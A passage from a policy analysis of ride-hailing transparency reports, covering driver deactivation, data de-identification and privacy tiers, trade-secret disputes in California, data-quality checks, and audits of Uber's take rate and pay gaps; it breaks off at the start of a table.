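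A platform is justified in quickly blocking a driver after a serious allegation, because it can repay lost earnings but cannot undo an assault. This supports a temporary block during an investigation, but it does not justify closing the account permanently without a hearing. It also has little bearing on cases involving expired documents or a 48% rating.

The hardest question is how much to tell the driver about a complaint. Drivers who know the exact time of the ride can often work out who complained, and may know where that passenger lives, but they cannot give their own account if they are told nothing. One compromise is to disclose the type of allegation and the week of the alleged incident, and to let an independent reviewer compare both accounts with the GPS record, messages and any recording. Recordings may become more common in Colorado, where the commission must write rules by June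 2028 that let drivers and passengers opt in to audio and video recording.

Paying innocent drivers for the earnings they lose would make quick blocks fairer at little cost. If the 60 reinstated drivers in the example each lost $1,800, the platform would owe $108,000, or $5.40 per active driver. However, having to pay for each mistake it admits would give the platform a reason to admit fewer, which is another argument for having someone outside the company decide appeals.

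Joe Schwieterman, a transport researcher at DePaul University, warned in the NBC Chicago report that lengthy appeals could go too far. The table would show how long appeals take, but it counts only the mistakes that harm drivers, so a platform could improve its figures by reinstating everyone. The table should also show how many drivers the platform kept or reinstated after a serious complaint, and how many of them received another within a year.

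### The other six policy indicators

Indicator 45 would break down safety incidents by category, outcome, time and place. Totals depend heavily on which categories they include. Colorado Senate Democrats count more than 15,500 Uber and Lyft riders and drivers who were sexually assaulted between 2017 and 2022, while the 400,000 reports for Uber alone also include other sexual misconduct. A report should define each category, list attacks on drivers separately, and give the number of rides so that readers can calculate a rate.

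Indicator 46 covers customer service enquiries. The most useful information would be the time until a person answers, the share of problems resolved, and the languages available. Drivers told Walk-Morris that they have to appeal through an app, which is particularly hard for those who speak English as a second language.

Indicator 47 is a list of new features in each location. It could be part of the log of algorithm changes, with the date each feature launched in each city. New security checks belong there too, because they may explain a sudden rise in deactivations.

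The next two indicators concern limits on pay. Indicator 48 covers the maximum a driver can earn from cleaning fees, waiting, stops and tips. For instance, drivers need to know in advance if a platform stops paying for a wait after 20 minutes. Indicator 49 covers minimum hourly earnings and how the platform calculates them. Platforms should say whether the calculation counts waiting time.

Indicator 50 is the rate card for every place that still uses one. A driver showed Nagaraj Rao and colleagues screenshots from either side of the Garden State Parkway in New Jersey. The rate was $1.23 a mile and 21 cents a minute to the east, but 70 cents a mile and 18 cents a minute to the west. A 5-mile, 15-minute ride would pay $9.30 if it started on the east side and $6.20 if it started on the west, although the pickups might be less than a mile apart. If platforms published the rates with a map of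 the zones, drivers could choose where to wait.

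## Publishing the data while protecting people and trade secrets

A rate card contains no personal information, so a platform can publish it unchanged. A ride record shows where somebody was and when, which can identify that person even without a name. In 2014, New York City released taxi trip records that unintentionally made some people identifiable.

### How a ride without a name can identify someone

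In 2014 Chris Whong obtained New York City's taxi records through a freedom of information request and published them. According to Pandurangan's *On Taxis and Rainbows* (2014), the file covered more than 173 million trips and gave the time and place of every pickup and drop-off. Officials had disguised the taxi numbers and drivers' licence numbers with a hash function, which always turns the same number into the same string of characters.

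A hash is hard to reverse, but there were only about 24 million possible numbers, so Pandurangan hashed all of them in less than two minutes. Matching the results against the hashes in the file decoded the whole file within an hour. Public lists link licence numbers to names, so anyone could then find out which driver had made each trip.

Random codes would have prevented this, because a random code has no connection with the licence number, but they would not have protected the passengers. Uber pointed out to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates ride-hailing in the state, that an analyst had identified customers of a strip club by comparing GPS coordinates in New York taxi records with other public information. The CPUC summarises Uber's argument in its *Decision Resolving Pending Transportation Network Company Claims of Confidentiality* (2025).

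Records without coordinates can also single out a ride. Schneider (2015), in *40% of NYC Taxi Trips are Uniquely Identified*, replaced the coordinates with census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand residents, and the times with the hour of pickup. For 40% of trips, no other taxi had gone between the same two tracts in the same hour. Jan Whittington and Feiyang Sun ran a similar test on Lyft's California records, and Lyft submitted the results to the CPUC. When the records gave census blocks, which are much smaller than tracts, and times to the second, nearly every ride was unique. When they gave ZIP codes and 15-minute intervals, 64% of rides from 2015 to 2017 were still unique.

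The commission rejected this evidence, stressing that a unique ride doesn't identify anyone by itself. Somebody has to know something about the ride already, so passengers have more to fear from people who know them than from strangers. A neighbour who saw a woman get into a car at 6:15 can look for the row and read where she got out, while a stranger reading the same row learns only that a car went from one ZIP code to another. Lyft gave the example of a suspicious spouse.

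The risk grows when somebody can link several rides to one person. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) tested whether four known times and places were enough to find all of a person's other trips in two sets of detailed GPS data without user codes. For the most exposed quarter of people in one dataset, the researchers recovered about 18 of 21 trips and wrongly included only one. Deleting the user codes therefore did not prevent linking, although the method worked less well on the second dataset and ride-hailing files usually contain much less detail than a GPS track.

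### What Chicago removes from a ride

Chicago receives detailed records from the platforms and makes them less precise before publishing. Suppose a passenger gets into a car outside a clinic at 6:14 pm and gets out at home at 6:50. The fare is $26.10 and the tip is $3.40. The table shows what the city receives, based on its reporting rules, and what it publishes, based on the rounding in its current public dataset.

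| Step | City receives | Public sees | What becomes harder to study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove identifiers | Driver's licence and vehicle numbers | Neither | One driver's day, or differences between drivers |
| Round times to 15 minutes | 6:14 and 6:50 | 6:15 and 6:45 | Short surges, or two drivers leaving a street together |
| Round fares to $2.50 | $26.10 | $25.00 | The division of the fare on short rides |
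| Round tips to $1 | $3.40 | $3.00 | Small differences in tips |
| Replace coordinates | Points accurate to about 11 metres | Two census tracts | Differences between nearby streets |
| Hide tracts with few rides | Both tracts | Two community areas | Neighbourhoods where people seldom take such rides |

The last step applies when two or fewer rides go between the same two tracts within 15 minutes. The city then publishes only the community areas, which are much larger (there are 77 of them and 866 tracts). If the ride from the clinic was the only one between its two tracts in that time, the public would see only that somebody travelled between two community areas.

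This rule hides which row belongs to the passenger, but it doesn't always hide where she went. If every ride that left her part of the city at 6:15 ended in the same tract, a neighbour could infer her destination without knowing which row was hers. This won't happen often in a busy area, but it could after a large event or at night.

The loss of detail is also uneven. On weekdays from November 2018 to February 2020, the city hid the tracts for about a quarter of rides. In the south and west of Chicago, where incomes tend to be lower, it hid them for more than half. An analyst who discards these rows will over-represent richer and busier areas, which is a serious problem when investigating whether platforms treat poor neighbourhoods worse. It is better to keep the rows and compare whole community areas.

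Rounding fares does less damage to averages over thousands of rides, because the errors mostly cancel out, but it can make calculations for a single ride badly wrong. Suppose the driver earns $5.00 of a $6.30 fare, and the city publishes the driver's pay beside the rounded fare of $7.50. The platform's share then appears to be 33% instead of 21%. A publisher can avoid this by calculating the share from the exact amounts and then rounding the result. Chicago does something similar with time. Its public file gives each trip's length in seconds, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of Ride-Hailing Travel Using a Large-scale Trip-Based Dataset* (2020), so the file still shows the clinic ride lasting 36 minutes although the rounded times are 30 minutes apart.

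California modelled its rules on Chicago's but rounds times to 30 minutes instead of 15. The CPUC was reassured that neither Uber nor Lyft had reported a privacy breach in Chicago in nine years. That is weak evidence, because someone who used the data to look up a neighbour's destination would have no reason to tell either company. The commission also rejected Uber's proposal to publish only groups of at least 11 matching trips, and it listed census blocks among the fields companies must publish. Passengers in California may therefore have less protection than those in Chicago, despite the longer interval.

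A regulator can test its privacy protections before publishing any data. It could recruit a few hundred volunteers, give a team the kind of facts about them that neighbours or colleagues would know, and count how many of the volunteers' destinations the team can work out from the protected data.

### Who should see which version

No single file can protect the privacy of a passenger who visits a clinic and also show whether two drivers received equal pay. The solution is to give different people different versions of the data.

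| | Driver | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rides and offers | The driver's own | All rides; totals for offers | Those the project needs | All |
| Driver's identity | Known | Removed | Random code, different for each project | Random code, the same on every platform |
| Times and money | Exact | Rounded | Exact | Exact |
| Places | Exact at first, later the district | Tract or community area | Tract, or finer if the project needs it | Coordinates |
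| Available | At once | After a month | After a month | Monthly, or sooner for an investigation |

Drivers need their full record to check their pay, but they don't need a passenger's home address for years. The platform could replace exact addresses with districts after 30 days, unless the driver or passenger has complained about the ride.

The driver codes given to researchers and regulators are pseudonyms that stay the same from ride to ride. The regulator should assign them at random and separately store the list that links them to licence numbers. Each research project should get its own set of codes, so that researchers can't combine files from different projects to build a fuller picture of one driver.

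Stable codes are riskier in a public file. Chicago's *Taxi Trips (2024-)* dataset includes a code that stays the same for each taxi. Someone who has taken the same taxi several times might be able to find its code and then its other trips. The city is more cautious with ride-hailing drivers. Smart Cities Dive reported that the public driver file gives the month each driver started, the city where they live and the number of trips they completed. Even these details could identify the only driver living in a small suburb.

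Vetted access needs enforceable conditions. Researchers should have to explain what they want to find out, promise not to identify anyone, and let the regulator check their tables for small groups before publication. They also need protection from the companies they study. In their policy memo, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues ask legislators to protect both researchers and workers, because many drivers they interviewed feared reprisals for talking to them.

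Colorado has part of this system. Its labour division must remove drivers' identities before releasing a company's filing, but anyone who requests a filing gets either the redacted version or nothing. A separate level of access for researchers would make the state's data much more useful.

### Files, corrections and retention

Chicago's platforms send the city at least five files by the 21st of each month, covering the previous month's trips, drivers, log-in sessions, vehicles and compensation. The files are CSVs, which any spreadsheet program can open, and the city prescribes their names. For example, "acme-driver-201603.csv" contains Acme's drivers for March 2016. Standard names let a program load years of files without anyone sorting them by hand. Each file also needs a data dictionary. Chicago keeps all earlier versions of its reporting manual and marks new fields, so an analyst can find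 out what a column meant in 2019.

The public should be able to download whole files or search them through a website or an API, which lets a program request data directly. But a search tool can expose individual passengers. Suppose it reports the number of rides and total fares for any tract and period with at least three rides. A user asks for rides in one tract between 6:00 and 6:15 and gets eight rides worth $188.50, then asks for 6:00 to 6:30 and gets nine rides worth $214.60. Subtracting the first total from the second reveals that one passenger's ride cost $26.10, even though both answers met the three-ride minimum. The simplest remedy is to run public searches only on data the regulator has already protected by rounding and suppression.

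Files this large will contain mistakes. The City of Chicago tells companies to fix errors before filing, or to explain what is wrong and how many records it affects. If a new kind of error occurs, they should test for it from then on. The city also publishes notices when it repairs its own data. Its *Fix* (2025), for example, announces corrected trip counts for drivers. A good correction notice gives the months and number of rows affected, along with the old and new totals. The old file should stay available so that researchers can check whether their results still hold. Drivers should also be able to report errors in their own records, since they are often the only people who know that a recorded wait or cancellation never happened.

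Nagaraj Rao and colleagues chose their retention periods, one year for platforms and seven for agencies, to balance the need to correct errors against the cost of storage. One year seems too short for platforms, because if an agency finds an error after 18 months, the platform will have deleted the records needed to correct it. Platforms should keep records until the agency has checked them and any dispute about them is over. For agencies, storage is a poor reason to delete anything, because Chicago's data grow by only 32 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a better reason, so an agency could keep ride records for seven years but delete the exact coordinates after two, once it has finished checking pay and mileage.

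### Which objections a delay can answer

Platforms object to publication on grounds of privacy, trade secrets and cost. Other objections are that it could help competitors collude and cause crowding in surge areas. Some of these objections are much weaker if the data appear a month after the rides.

| Objection | Live data | Data a month old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Very strong: somebody could follow a passenger | Still strong unless the data are coarse |
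| Trade secrets | Competitors could copy prices and bonuses at once | Weaker, though patterns of demand keep some value |
| Cost | A live feed needs constant maintenance | Small for a monthly file |
| Collusion | Strong for bonuses that competitors can't otherwise see | Weaker, but still a risk |
| Crowding | Strong | Mostly gone |

Delaying publication stops a stalker from using the data to wait at a drop-off, but a month-old record can still reveal a visit to a clinic. Protecting privacy therefore depends on rounding, suppression and tiered access. These work less well for small platforms. Nomad, a small company that runs rides for transit agencies, told the CPUC that on an average day in spring 2022, 41% of its trips were the only ones to start in their census tract. For such a company, it may be best to publish only monthly totals.

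### Trade secrets in California

In 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let ride-hailing companies file their annual reports confidentially because the industry was new, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The CPUC ended this arrangement in 2020. Uber and Lyft had no serious rivals by then, and the CPUC concluded that the claim of competitive harm "lacks factual support".

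The commission later accepted more of the companies' case. Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect it, and it is valuable because others don't know it. In 2025, the commission found that the trip data met all three conditions. Lyft had shown, for example, that other firms buy and sell data on people's movements. Washington State's Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 about Uber's and Lyft's reports by ZIP code, though it called the question "a close call".

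The commission still ordered the companies to publish most of the data. California does not protect trade secrets absolutely, so the commission weighed the companies' interests against the public's. Cities need the data to plan roads, check that drivers serve every neighbourhood and investigate possible legal violations. San Francisco had spent hundreds of staff hours and tens of thousands of dollars looking for substitutes. Lyft also argued that publication would be an unreasonable search and would take its property without compensation, but the commission rejected both claims.

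At least three California judges rejected Uber's claims that evidence had to stay confidential to protect trade secrets, and one found them "seriously misleading", according to the San Francisco Public Press. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite these rulings as a sign that such claims are overstated. But those cases concerned injuries in road accidents, so they are weak evidence of how valuable ride records are to a competitor. The 2025 decision is a better argument for publication, because the commission accepted that the data were valuable and ordered their release anyway.

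The decision leaves a large gap for drivers, though. Companies must include the fare in the public reports but can remove drivers' pay, so readers can't calculate the platform's share. New York publishes both amounts for every ride, and Uber and Lyft still operate there, so publishing drivers' pay in California probably wouldn't do them serious harm.

The decision also doesn't settle how much platforms must disclose about their algorithms, because the commission had not asked for them. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues argue that a platform can describe a model's inputs and outputs while keeping its code and learned parameters secret. They admit that disclosing surge models could weaken a company's competitive advantage and make companies' pricing more alike. A regulator could receive the exact influence of each factor but publish it in broad bands. In Europe, after the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*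 judgment, an authority or a court, rather than the platform, decides disputed claims of secrecy.

California's procedure has caused long delays. Companies had to justify each claim of confidentiality with a sworn declaration, which is sensible, but they filed new motions every year, and the commission did not decide on the reports for 2021 until August 2025. It has now set a template that lists which fields are public and which are confidential, and companies may request secrecy only for new kinds of information. A legislature that sets up a transparency report should decide whether each field is public before the first filing. Disputes in California continue. *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data* (Rosenfeld, 2026) reported in October that San Francisco officials were still asking for information on collisions and assaults.

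### What publication costs

Chicago spent about $35,000 to set up its data system and spends about $65,000 a year to run it, according to rough estimates that city officials gave Nagaraj Rao and colleagues. Public hosting accounts for $45,000 of the yearly cost and internal databases for $15,000. Another $4,000 pays for an analyst's time, about an hour a week.

These figures exclude what the companies spend on preparing the files, and an hour a week is not enough to check the files properly or supervise outside researchers. Colorado budgeted $164,741 for the first year of its law, although that included complaints and investigations. Publication would be cheap for Uber even at several times Chicago's cost, because Uber already collects nearly all the data to run its business. It could be expensive for a drivers' co-operative, but a public agency could host the files and provide free software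 to prepare them.

### Collusion and crowded surge areas

Competing platforms normally have a reason to offer drivers better bonuses. If Lyft raises a bonus from $100 to $150, some drivers will switch from Uber. If Uber can see the new bonus in a public feed and match it within minutes, Lyft gains few drivers and pays more for those it already has. Both companies may therefore keep their bonuses at $100 without discussing it.

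Delaying publication by a month gives Lyft several weeks to benefit from a higher bonus before the report reveals it, which restores much of the incentive to offer one. But two companies that have settled on low bonuses could still use monthly reports to check that neither has raised them. To make this harder, the public version could give bonuses in broad bands, with the exact terms reported only to the regulator. Those exact terms would also help a competition authority detect collusion, which is difficult when only the companies know what they offered.

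Crowding is mainly a problem with live data. Suppose a surge area has work for 20 more drivers, and 60 see it on a public map and drive there. Forty will waste petrol, and passengers elsewhere will wait longer. Uber already shows its own drivers a live heat map, so a public feed would worsen an existing problem, mostly by attracting drivers who use other apps.

Last month's map doesn't show drivers where prices are surging tonight. Drivers might still gather at a stadium because the archive shows high surges there every Friday, but if too many come, the surges will shrink and the next month's archive will show the drop. A city that wants to know whether its archive causes crowding should also check the messages that platforms send drivers, which the City of Chicago can request. If 60 drivers had received a message about the stadium on the evening it was crowded, the archive probably wouldn't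 be the cause.

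## Checking the figures and testing pay decisions

A platform can file its report on time and in the right format but still get the figures wrong, so regulators and researchers should check the figures before using them to judge how the platform pays its drivers. Most of the checks need only arithmetic.

### Figures that contradict each other

The table gives invented examples of errors that a regulator could find in exact ride records.

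| Check | Example of a failure | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The parts of the payment add up to the whole | The rider paid $34.00, but the parts total $31.50 | The company left out a $2.50 toll |
| Times are in the right order | The ride starts at 6:14, but the driver accepts it at 6:16 | Two clocks disagree |
| The speed is possible | 36 miles in 12 minutes, or 180 miles an hour | The distance should be 3.6 miles |
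| The route is at least as long as a straight line | 2 miles between places 5 miles apart | The phone lost its GPS signal |
| Nobody drives two cars at once | One driver's unshared rides overlap by ten minutes | Two people share an account, or the driver code is wrong |
| Separate files agree | The ride file has 60 rides for a driver, the monthly total 64 | Four rides are missing |

Any large file will fail some of these checks, so the pattern of failures matters more than the number. If 0.2% of rides fail a check in most months and 4% fail in June, something probably changed in June. A file of ten million rides with no failures would also be suspicious, because the company may have deleted the rows that failed. Companies should report how many rows they delete and why.

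Figures can add up and still be false, for example if a company understates both the rider's payment and its own share by $2. To catch this, a regulator needs evidence from outside the company, such as passengers' and drivers' receipts.

### Checking against drivers' own records

A regulator can look for missing rides by asking randomly chosen drivers for their receipts, picking some of those rides at random and searching for them in the company's file.

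**chance of finding at least one missing ride = 1 − (1 − share of rides missing)^(number of receipts checked)**

If the company left out 1% of rides, checking 50 receipts gives a 39% chance of finding a missing ride, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance. The regulator should choose the drivers whose receipts are checked, since volunteers may have had more trouble with the company than most drivers.

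This method needs a file of every ride. Colorado collects only one ride in a thousand, so the regulator could expect to find fewer than one of the 300 rides even if the company were honest. However, Colorado also collects half-yearly totals for every driver, which should equal the sum of the driver's six monthly summaries.

European drivers can request their data from the company, but the files take a lot of work to analyse. Uber typically sent each driver in the study by Binns and colleagues 40 to 45 files, with no trip number to connect them. The researchers had to use timestamps to match payments to trips.

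They also found that the meaning of one column had changed. Until February 2022, the "original fare" was the price the passenger paid, and Uber's commission was always the advertised 20% or, later, 25% of it. Then the commission charges disappeared and the "original fare" no longer seemed to be the passenger's price. Drivers and passengers confirmed that it matched that price again from February 2023. The researchers could not calculate take rates for the year in between, and anyone who relied on the column's name would have got them wrong.

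### FairFare: 76,625 rides from 45 drivers

American drivers generally have no equivalent right to their data. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built a web tool with a Colorado drivers' union to measure Uber's take rate (*FairFare*, 2025).

The researchers first proposed putting a QR code in each car so that passengers could report what they had paid. Union members feared that passengers would complain and Uber would deactivate the drivers. The team instead used Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves workers' pay records from their platform accounts with their permission. The study covers only Uber because Argyle's records included the passenger's price for Uber but not for Lyft. To test the data, two of the researchers took rides together, one as driver and one as passenger, and found that Argyle's figures matched what both their screens showed.

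The union recruited 45 drivers by email, through WhatsApp and at the local airport. The project ran for 18 months, but the drivers shared their full histories, so the 76,625 rides go back to January 2017. The researchers used this formula:

**take rate = platform's fees ÷ (rider's price − tip) × 100**

| Average per ride | All rides | Surge rides | Airport rides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rider's price | $24.71 | $30.64 | $58.74 |
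| Uber's fees | $7.44 | $10.38 | $17.31 |
| Driver's base pay | $13.60 | $13.80 | $30.12 |
| Tip | $2.82 | $3.36 | $7.54 |
| Remainder (by subtraction) | $0.85 | $3.10 | $3.77 |
| Take rate in the study | 30% | 31% | 29% |
| Take rate calculated from these averages | 34% | 38% | 34% |

The last two rows may differ because the study averages the take rates of individual rides. The $3.10 remainder matters more than this difference. On surge rides, passengers paid $5.93 more than the overall average but drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher, and the researchers conclude that Uber doesn't fully pass on the benefit of surges. However, they left bonuses out of their calculation. If the remainder was largely surge pay, drivers received more of the extra money than the 20-cent increase in base pay. Even so, Uber's fees were $2.94 higher on these rides.

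The take rate peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022 and was about 24% in 2024. Before seeing their own results, drivers guessed that Uber kept 55%. The actual figure for the drivers who answered was 33%, and they thought 21% would be fair.

These figures can't be assumed to represent all of Colorado's drivers, because 45 volunteers from one union may differ from the rest. The study also excludes rides on which Uber lost money, which raises the average take rate. If Uber keeps 30% of each of nine fares and loses 20% on a tenth, its average take rate is 25%, but without the tenth ride it is 30%. One of the researchers discloses working part-time as an organiser for the union.

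Two union organisers told the researchers that the data had helped them decide what to demand in Colorado's transparency bill. Rides with take rates of 80% or more were particularly useful because they supported drivers' anecdotes. The averages were less useful for campaigning because they were lower than drivers had believed. By late November 2024, more than 500 drivers across the country had contributed data on over 800,000 rides.

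### Testing whether two drivers get equal pay

An average take rate doesn't show whether Uber pays two drivers the same for the same work. To test that, an analyst needs to compare rides that are alike in every relevant way except the driver. The rides should be of the same service type, start and end in the same small areas, begin within a few minutes of each other and cover nearly the same distance.

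The analyst should compare offers, because average pay for completed rides can differ even when the platform treats drivers equally. Suppose two drivers each receive offers of $10, $14 and $18. One accepts all three and averages $14 a ride, while the other declines the $10 offer and averages $16.

A regression can combine thousands of such comparisons:

**log(pay offered) = match group + b × driver group + c × log(miles) + d × log(minutes) + e × minutes to pickup + remainder**

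The match group gives each set of similar offers its own baseline, so the regression compares offers only within the set. The driver group is 1 for the drivers being studied, such as women, and 0 for the others. If *b* is −0.04, women were offered about 4% less for similar rides. The analyst also needs a margin of error that accounts for many offers going to the same driver, since 10,000 offers to 20 drivers are much weaker evidence than 10,000 offers to 5,000 drivers. A 4% gap is worth investigating if the margin of error is 1 percentage point, but may be due to chance if the margin is 6 points.

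A confounder is something other than the driver's group that affects pay and differs between the groups. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), a reply to the magazine's test of its prices, names several:

- **Pickup distance.** Uber pays more when the driver has further to travel to the passenger.
- **Timing.** Prices can change within seconds, so the analyst needs the time on the platform's server. A screenshot shows only the minute.
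- **Location.** GPS can place two phones that are side by side at different pickup points.
- **The test itself.** A burst of requests from volunteers can look like a rise in demand.

Ordinary offer records avoid the last problem because nobody stages the rides. The analyst should also leave out tips, record quests separately, and compare only offers from the same version of the pay algorithm.

The driver's tier is harder to deal with, because in some cities it affects pay. Suppose women are offered 4% less than men overall, but only 1% less than men in the same tier. Most of the gap then comes from differences in tier. This doesn't settle whether the platform is fair, because women may be in lower tiers due to passengers' prejudice or because they cancel rides that feel unsafe. The analyst should publish both results.

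### What a gap in pay proves

A gap that remains after these adjustments shows that one group received lower offers for similar rides. It doesn't show which input caused this or whether anyone intended it, and the analyst may have missed a confounder. The regulator should then make the platform recalculate the offers without the suspect input. Whether the gap is unlawful depends on the law and the group concerned. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, a 2023 article by the law professor Veena Dubal, proposes a ban that workers could not waive.

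Finding no pay gap on similar rides doesn't rule out unequal treatment either, since the platform may pay everyone equally for each ride but send the best rides to certain drivers. Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". To detect unequal access to good rides, an analyst has to compare the offers that drivers waiting in the same area received per hour.

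Pay could also depend on the individual driver even if no group is paid less on average. To test this, the analyst can shuffle the driver codes within each set of similar offers, say 1,000 times, and calculate each time how much average pay differs between drivers. If the real differences are larger than those in 990 of the shuffles, they are probably not due to chance. The platform may be personalising pay, or some drivers may usually wait further from their passengers.

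### Two rate cards on one highway

A New Jersey driver showed Nagaraj Rao and colleagues screenshots of two rate cards, one paying $1.23 a mile and the other $0.70. This is a good lead for such a test, because the screenshots show that two rates existed but not why. The rate might depend on where the ride starts or where the driver is registered, or the cards might be for different services.

An analyst could take rides of the same service, in the same week, that started within half a mile of the highway, and regress base pay on miles and minutes separately for each side. This should recover the two rates. Rides by drivers who work on both sides are the most useful. If these drivers earn $1.23 a mile on the east side and $0.70 on the west, the rate depends on the pickup, but if they keep the same rate when they cross, it depends on the driver.

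If the rate depends on the pickup location, the platform isn't paying two drivers differently for the same ride. The boundary could still be unfair to people who live and work on the western side, and a regulator could reasonably ask why the platform pays 43% less per mile there.

### What one ride in a thousand can show

Suppose 30,000 drivers complete ten million rides in six months. A sample of one ride in a thousand has 10,000 records, or about one for every three drivers. If all the drivers are equally busy, about 21,500 won't appear in the sample, 7,200 will appear once and 1,300 will appear more than once.

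This is plenty for a statewide average. If pay typically varies by about $10 from ride to ride (the standard deviation), the margin of error is:

**1.96 × $10 ÷ √10,000 = about $0.20**

The sample gives less precise estimates for smaller areas. If the rides are spread evenly over 200 postal areas, each area has 50 records, and the estimate of its average pay has a margin of error of about $2.77. An official could tell from the sample that average pay in Colorado had fallen by 50 cents, but not that it had fallen by $2 in one postal area.

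Sampling reduces the data for matched comparisons most, because both rides in a pair have to be in the sample. Each ride has a one in a thousand chance of being included, so a pair has a one in a million chance. If the full file has five million pairs of similar rides, the sample will contain about five.

A regulator could get far more pairs from the same number of records by grouping the half-year's rides by the small area and quarter-hour in which they started, choosing one group in a thousand at random, and collecting every ride in the chosen groups. This would keep about 5,000 of the five million pairs. The statewide average would become less precise, because rides from the same place and time resemble each other. Comparing drivers over months requires another sample, consisting of all the rides of randomly chosen drivers. Thirty drivers would supply about 10,000 records, but 30 people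 are too few to represent the state. A regulator with access to the full file would not have to make these compromises.

### The Oxford audit of British drivers

Binns and colleagues had complete trip histories, but only for 258 drivers. The drivers' 1.5 million trips date from 2016 to 2024, so the researchers could compare pay before and after dynamic pricing began. The hourly pay figures below are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs.

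| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers' hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Drivers' hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's revenue after drivers' pay, per hour of dispatch and passenger time | £8.47 | £11.70 |

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It also said that its average weekly share had been stable for several years. The researchers acknowledge that the unchanged mean supports Uber on this point, but Uber's revenue can rise a lot while the mean stays the same. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £50 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £21 instead of the £15 it would get by taking 25% of each. The researchers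 found this pattern in their data, with Uber's share rising and the driver's earnings per minute falling as fares increased.

The study also followed 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before and the year after the change. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a larger drop than among all drivers, although the figures show a smaller one. Perhaps only the figures for all drivers are adjusted for inflation.

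Pay also became predictable again after the change that had made it unpredictable. The researchers trained models on one year's trips and tested them on the next year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but those trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. Models trained on 2023 trips then scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers may be able to learn the new pattern if Uber keeps it unchanged for long enough.

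The study can't prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed too. Dynamic pricing began in London in February 2023 and reached the rest of the country by that summer, so cities that didn't have it yet could have served as a control group. But Uber never announced the exact dates, which a public log of algorithm changes would have supplied. The drivers studied had also signed up with Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have been less satisfied than most of Uber's 100,000 British drivers.

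### Fares in Chicago

Passengers' fares have been audited for longer. Binns and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan that found unequal prices between neighbourhoods. Consumer Reports, apparently describing the same study, says it found that Uber and Lyft charged more in Chicago for trips connected with lower-income and non-white neighbourhoods. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" because it relied on the demographics of neighbourhoods.

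Lyft has a point, since such data can't show that a Black passenger pays more than a white passenger on the same street. Prices may also be higher in a neighbourhood because few drivers wait there. But residents pay the higher price whatever the reason, and a city may want to address it. Chicago's public file leaves out drivers' pay, so nobody can use it to repeat the study for pay.

### Two audits from 2026

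In March and April 2026, 174 volunteers for Consumer Reports checked prices on the same routes at nearly the same time. Across 30 routes, the median difference between the highest and lowest groups of prices was 42.4%. In Atlanta, 37 people looked up the same 5-mile Lyft ride within one minute. Before discounts, most saw either about $12.93 or $14.99.

Uber replied that more than 80% of the undiscounted fares it was shown were within 5% of the median for their route. Both findings can be true, because Uber's figure describes fares near the median and the other finding describes the extremes. Lyft suggested that the volunteers had raised demand themselves, but Christo Wilson, a computer scientist who has audited both companies' prices, doubted that a few dozen people could do that. The test shows that passengers get different prices, but not that their personal data are the reason. The companies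 deny personalising base fares, and Consumer Reports doesn't dispute this.

In a better test for personalisation, volunteers would swap phones and positions and repeat the request many times. If one account kept getting the higher price in every position, the account would be the likely cause. Drivers could test their offers similarly, though less easily, because they can't request one.

Consumer Reports also tested how the fare is divided. In Portland, Oregon, volunteers requested rides until the app matched them with a driver from a group affiliated with the local drivers' union, and then compared receipts. Uber and Lyft kept between 43% and 49.5% of the fare. Uber objected that the drivers were waiting within a few feet of the passengers, which lowered their pay for the pickup and raised Uber's share. This is a fair criticism of the test's design. Uber also objected that the figure includes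 insurance, which is a question of how to define the company's share. Uber says its share is around 20% after insurance. Insurance took from 14% of the average fare in Colorado to 31% in California, but Uber gives no figure for Oregon.

In the other audit, Len Sherman of Columbia Business School studied about 50,000 trips over nine years by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation* reports that each had driven for Uber in the same city for at least five years. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar in Uber's early years and about 60 cents after pay cuts in 2019. By 2026, it adds, Uber's share had passed 50% in many cities. The audit can illustrate such a trend,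 but three drivers are too few to establish it nationally.

Sherman also compared one driver's trips along the same 60-mile route. Sellers reports 100 trips, while Benzinga's *Uber's Insurance Charges Varied by Ride Despite the Same Route and Driver* reports 120. Uber's reported costs for insurance and operations ranged from $13.75 to $50.00 a trip. In a regression, the day, hour and type of service did not explain the variation, but higher fares and lower driver pay were both associated with higher costs. Uber did not immediately respond to Benzinga.

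Sellers concludes that the algorithm "is pricing workers", but subtraction alone could produce the same result. Suppose a passenger pays $150 and Uber records $20 as its fee. That leaves $40 for costs if the driver earns $90, and $50 if the driver earns $80. The regression is good evidence that the reported costs don't reflect the risk of each trip, but not evidence of how Uber sets pay. A regulator should ask Uber for the formula behind the charge.

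### Why the take rates disagree

| Source | Drivers and period | Platform's share | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
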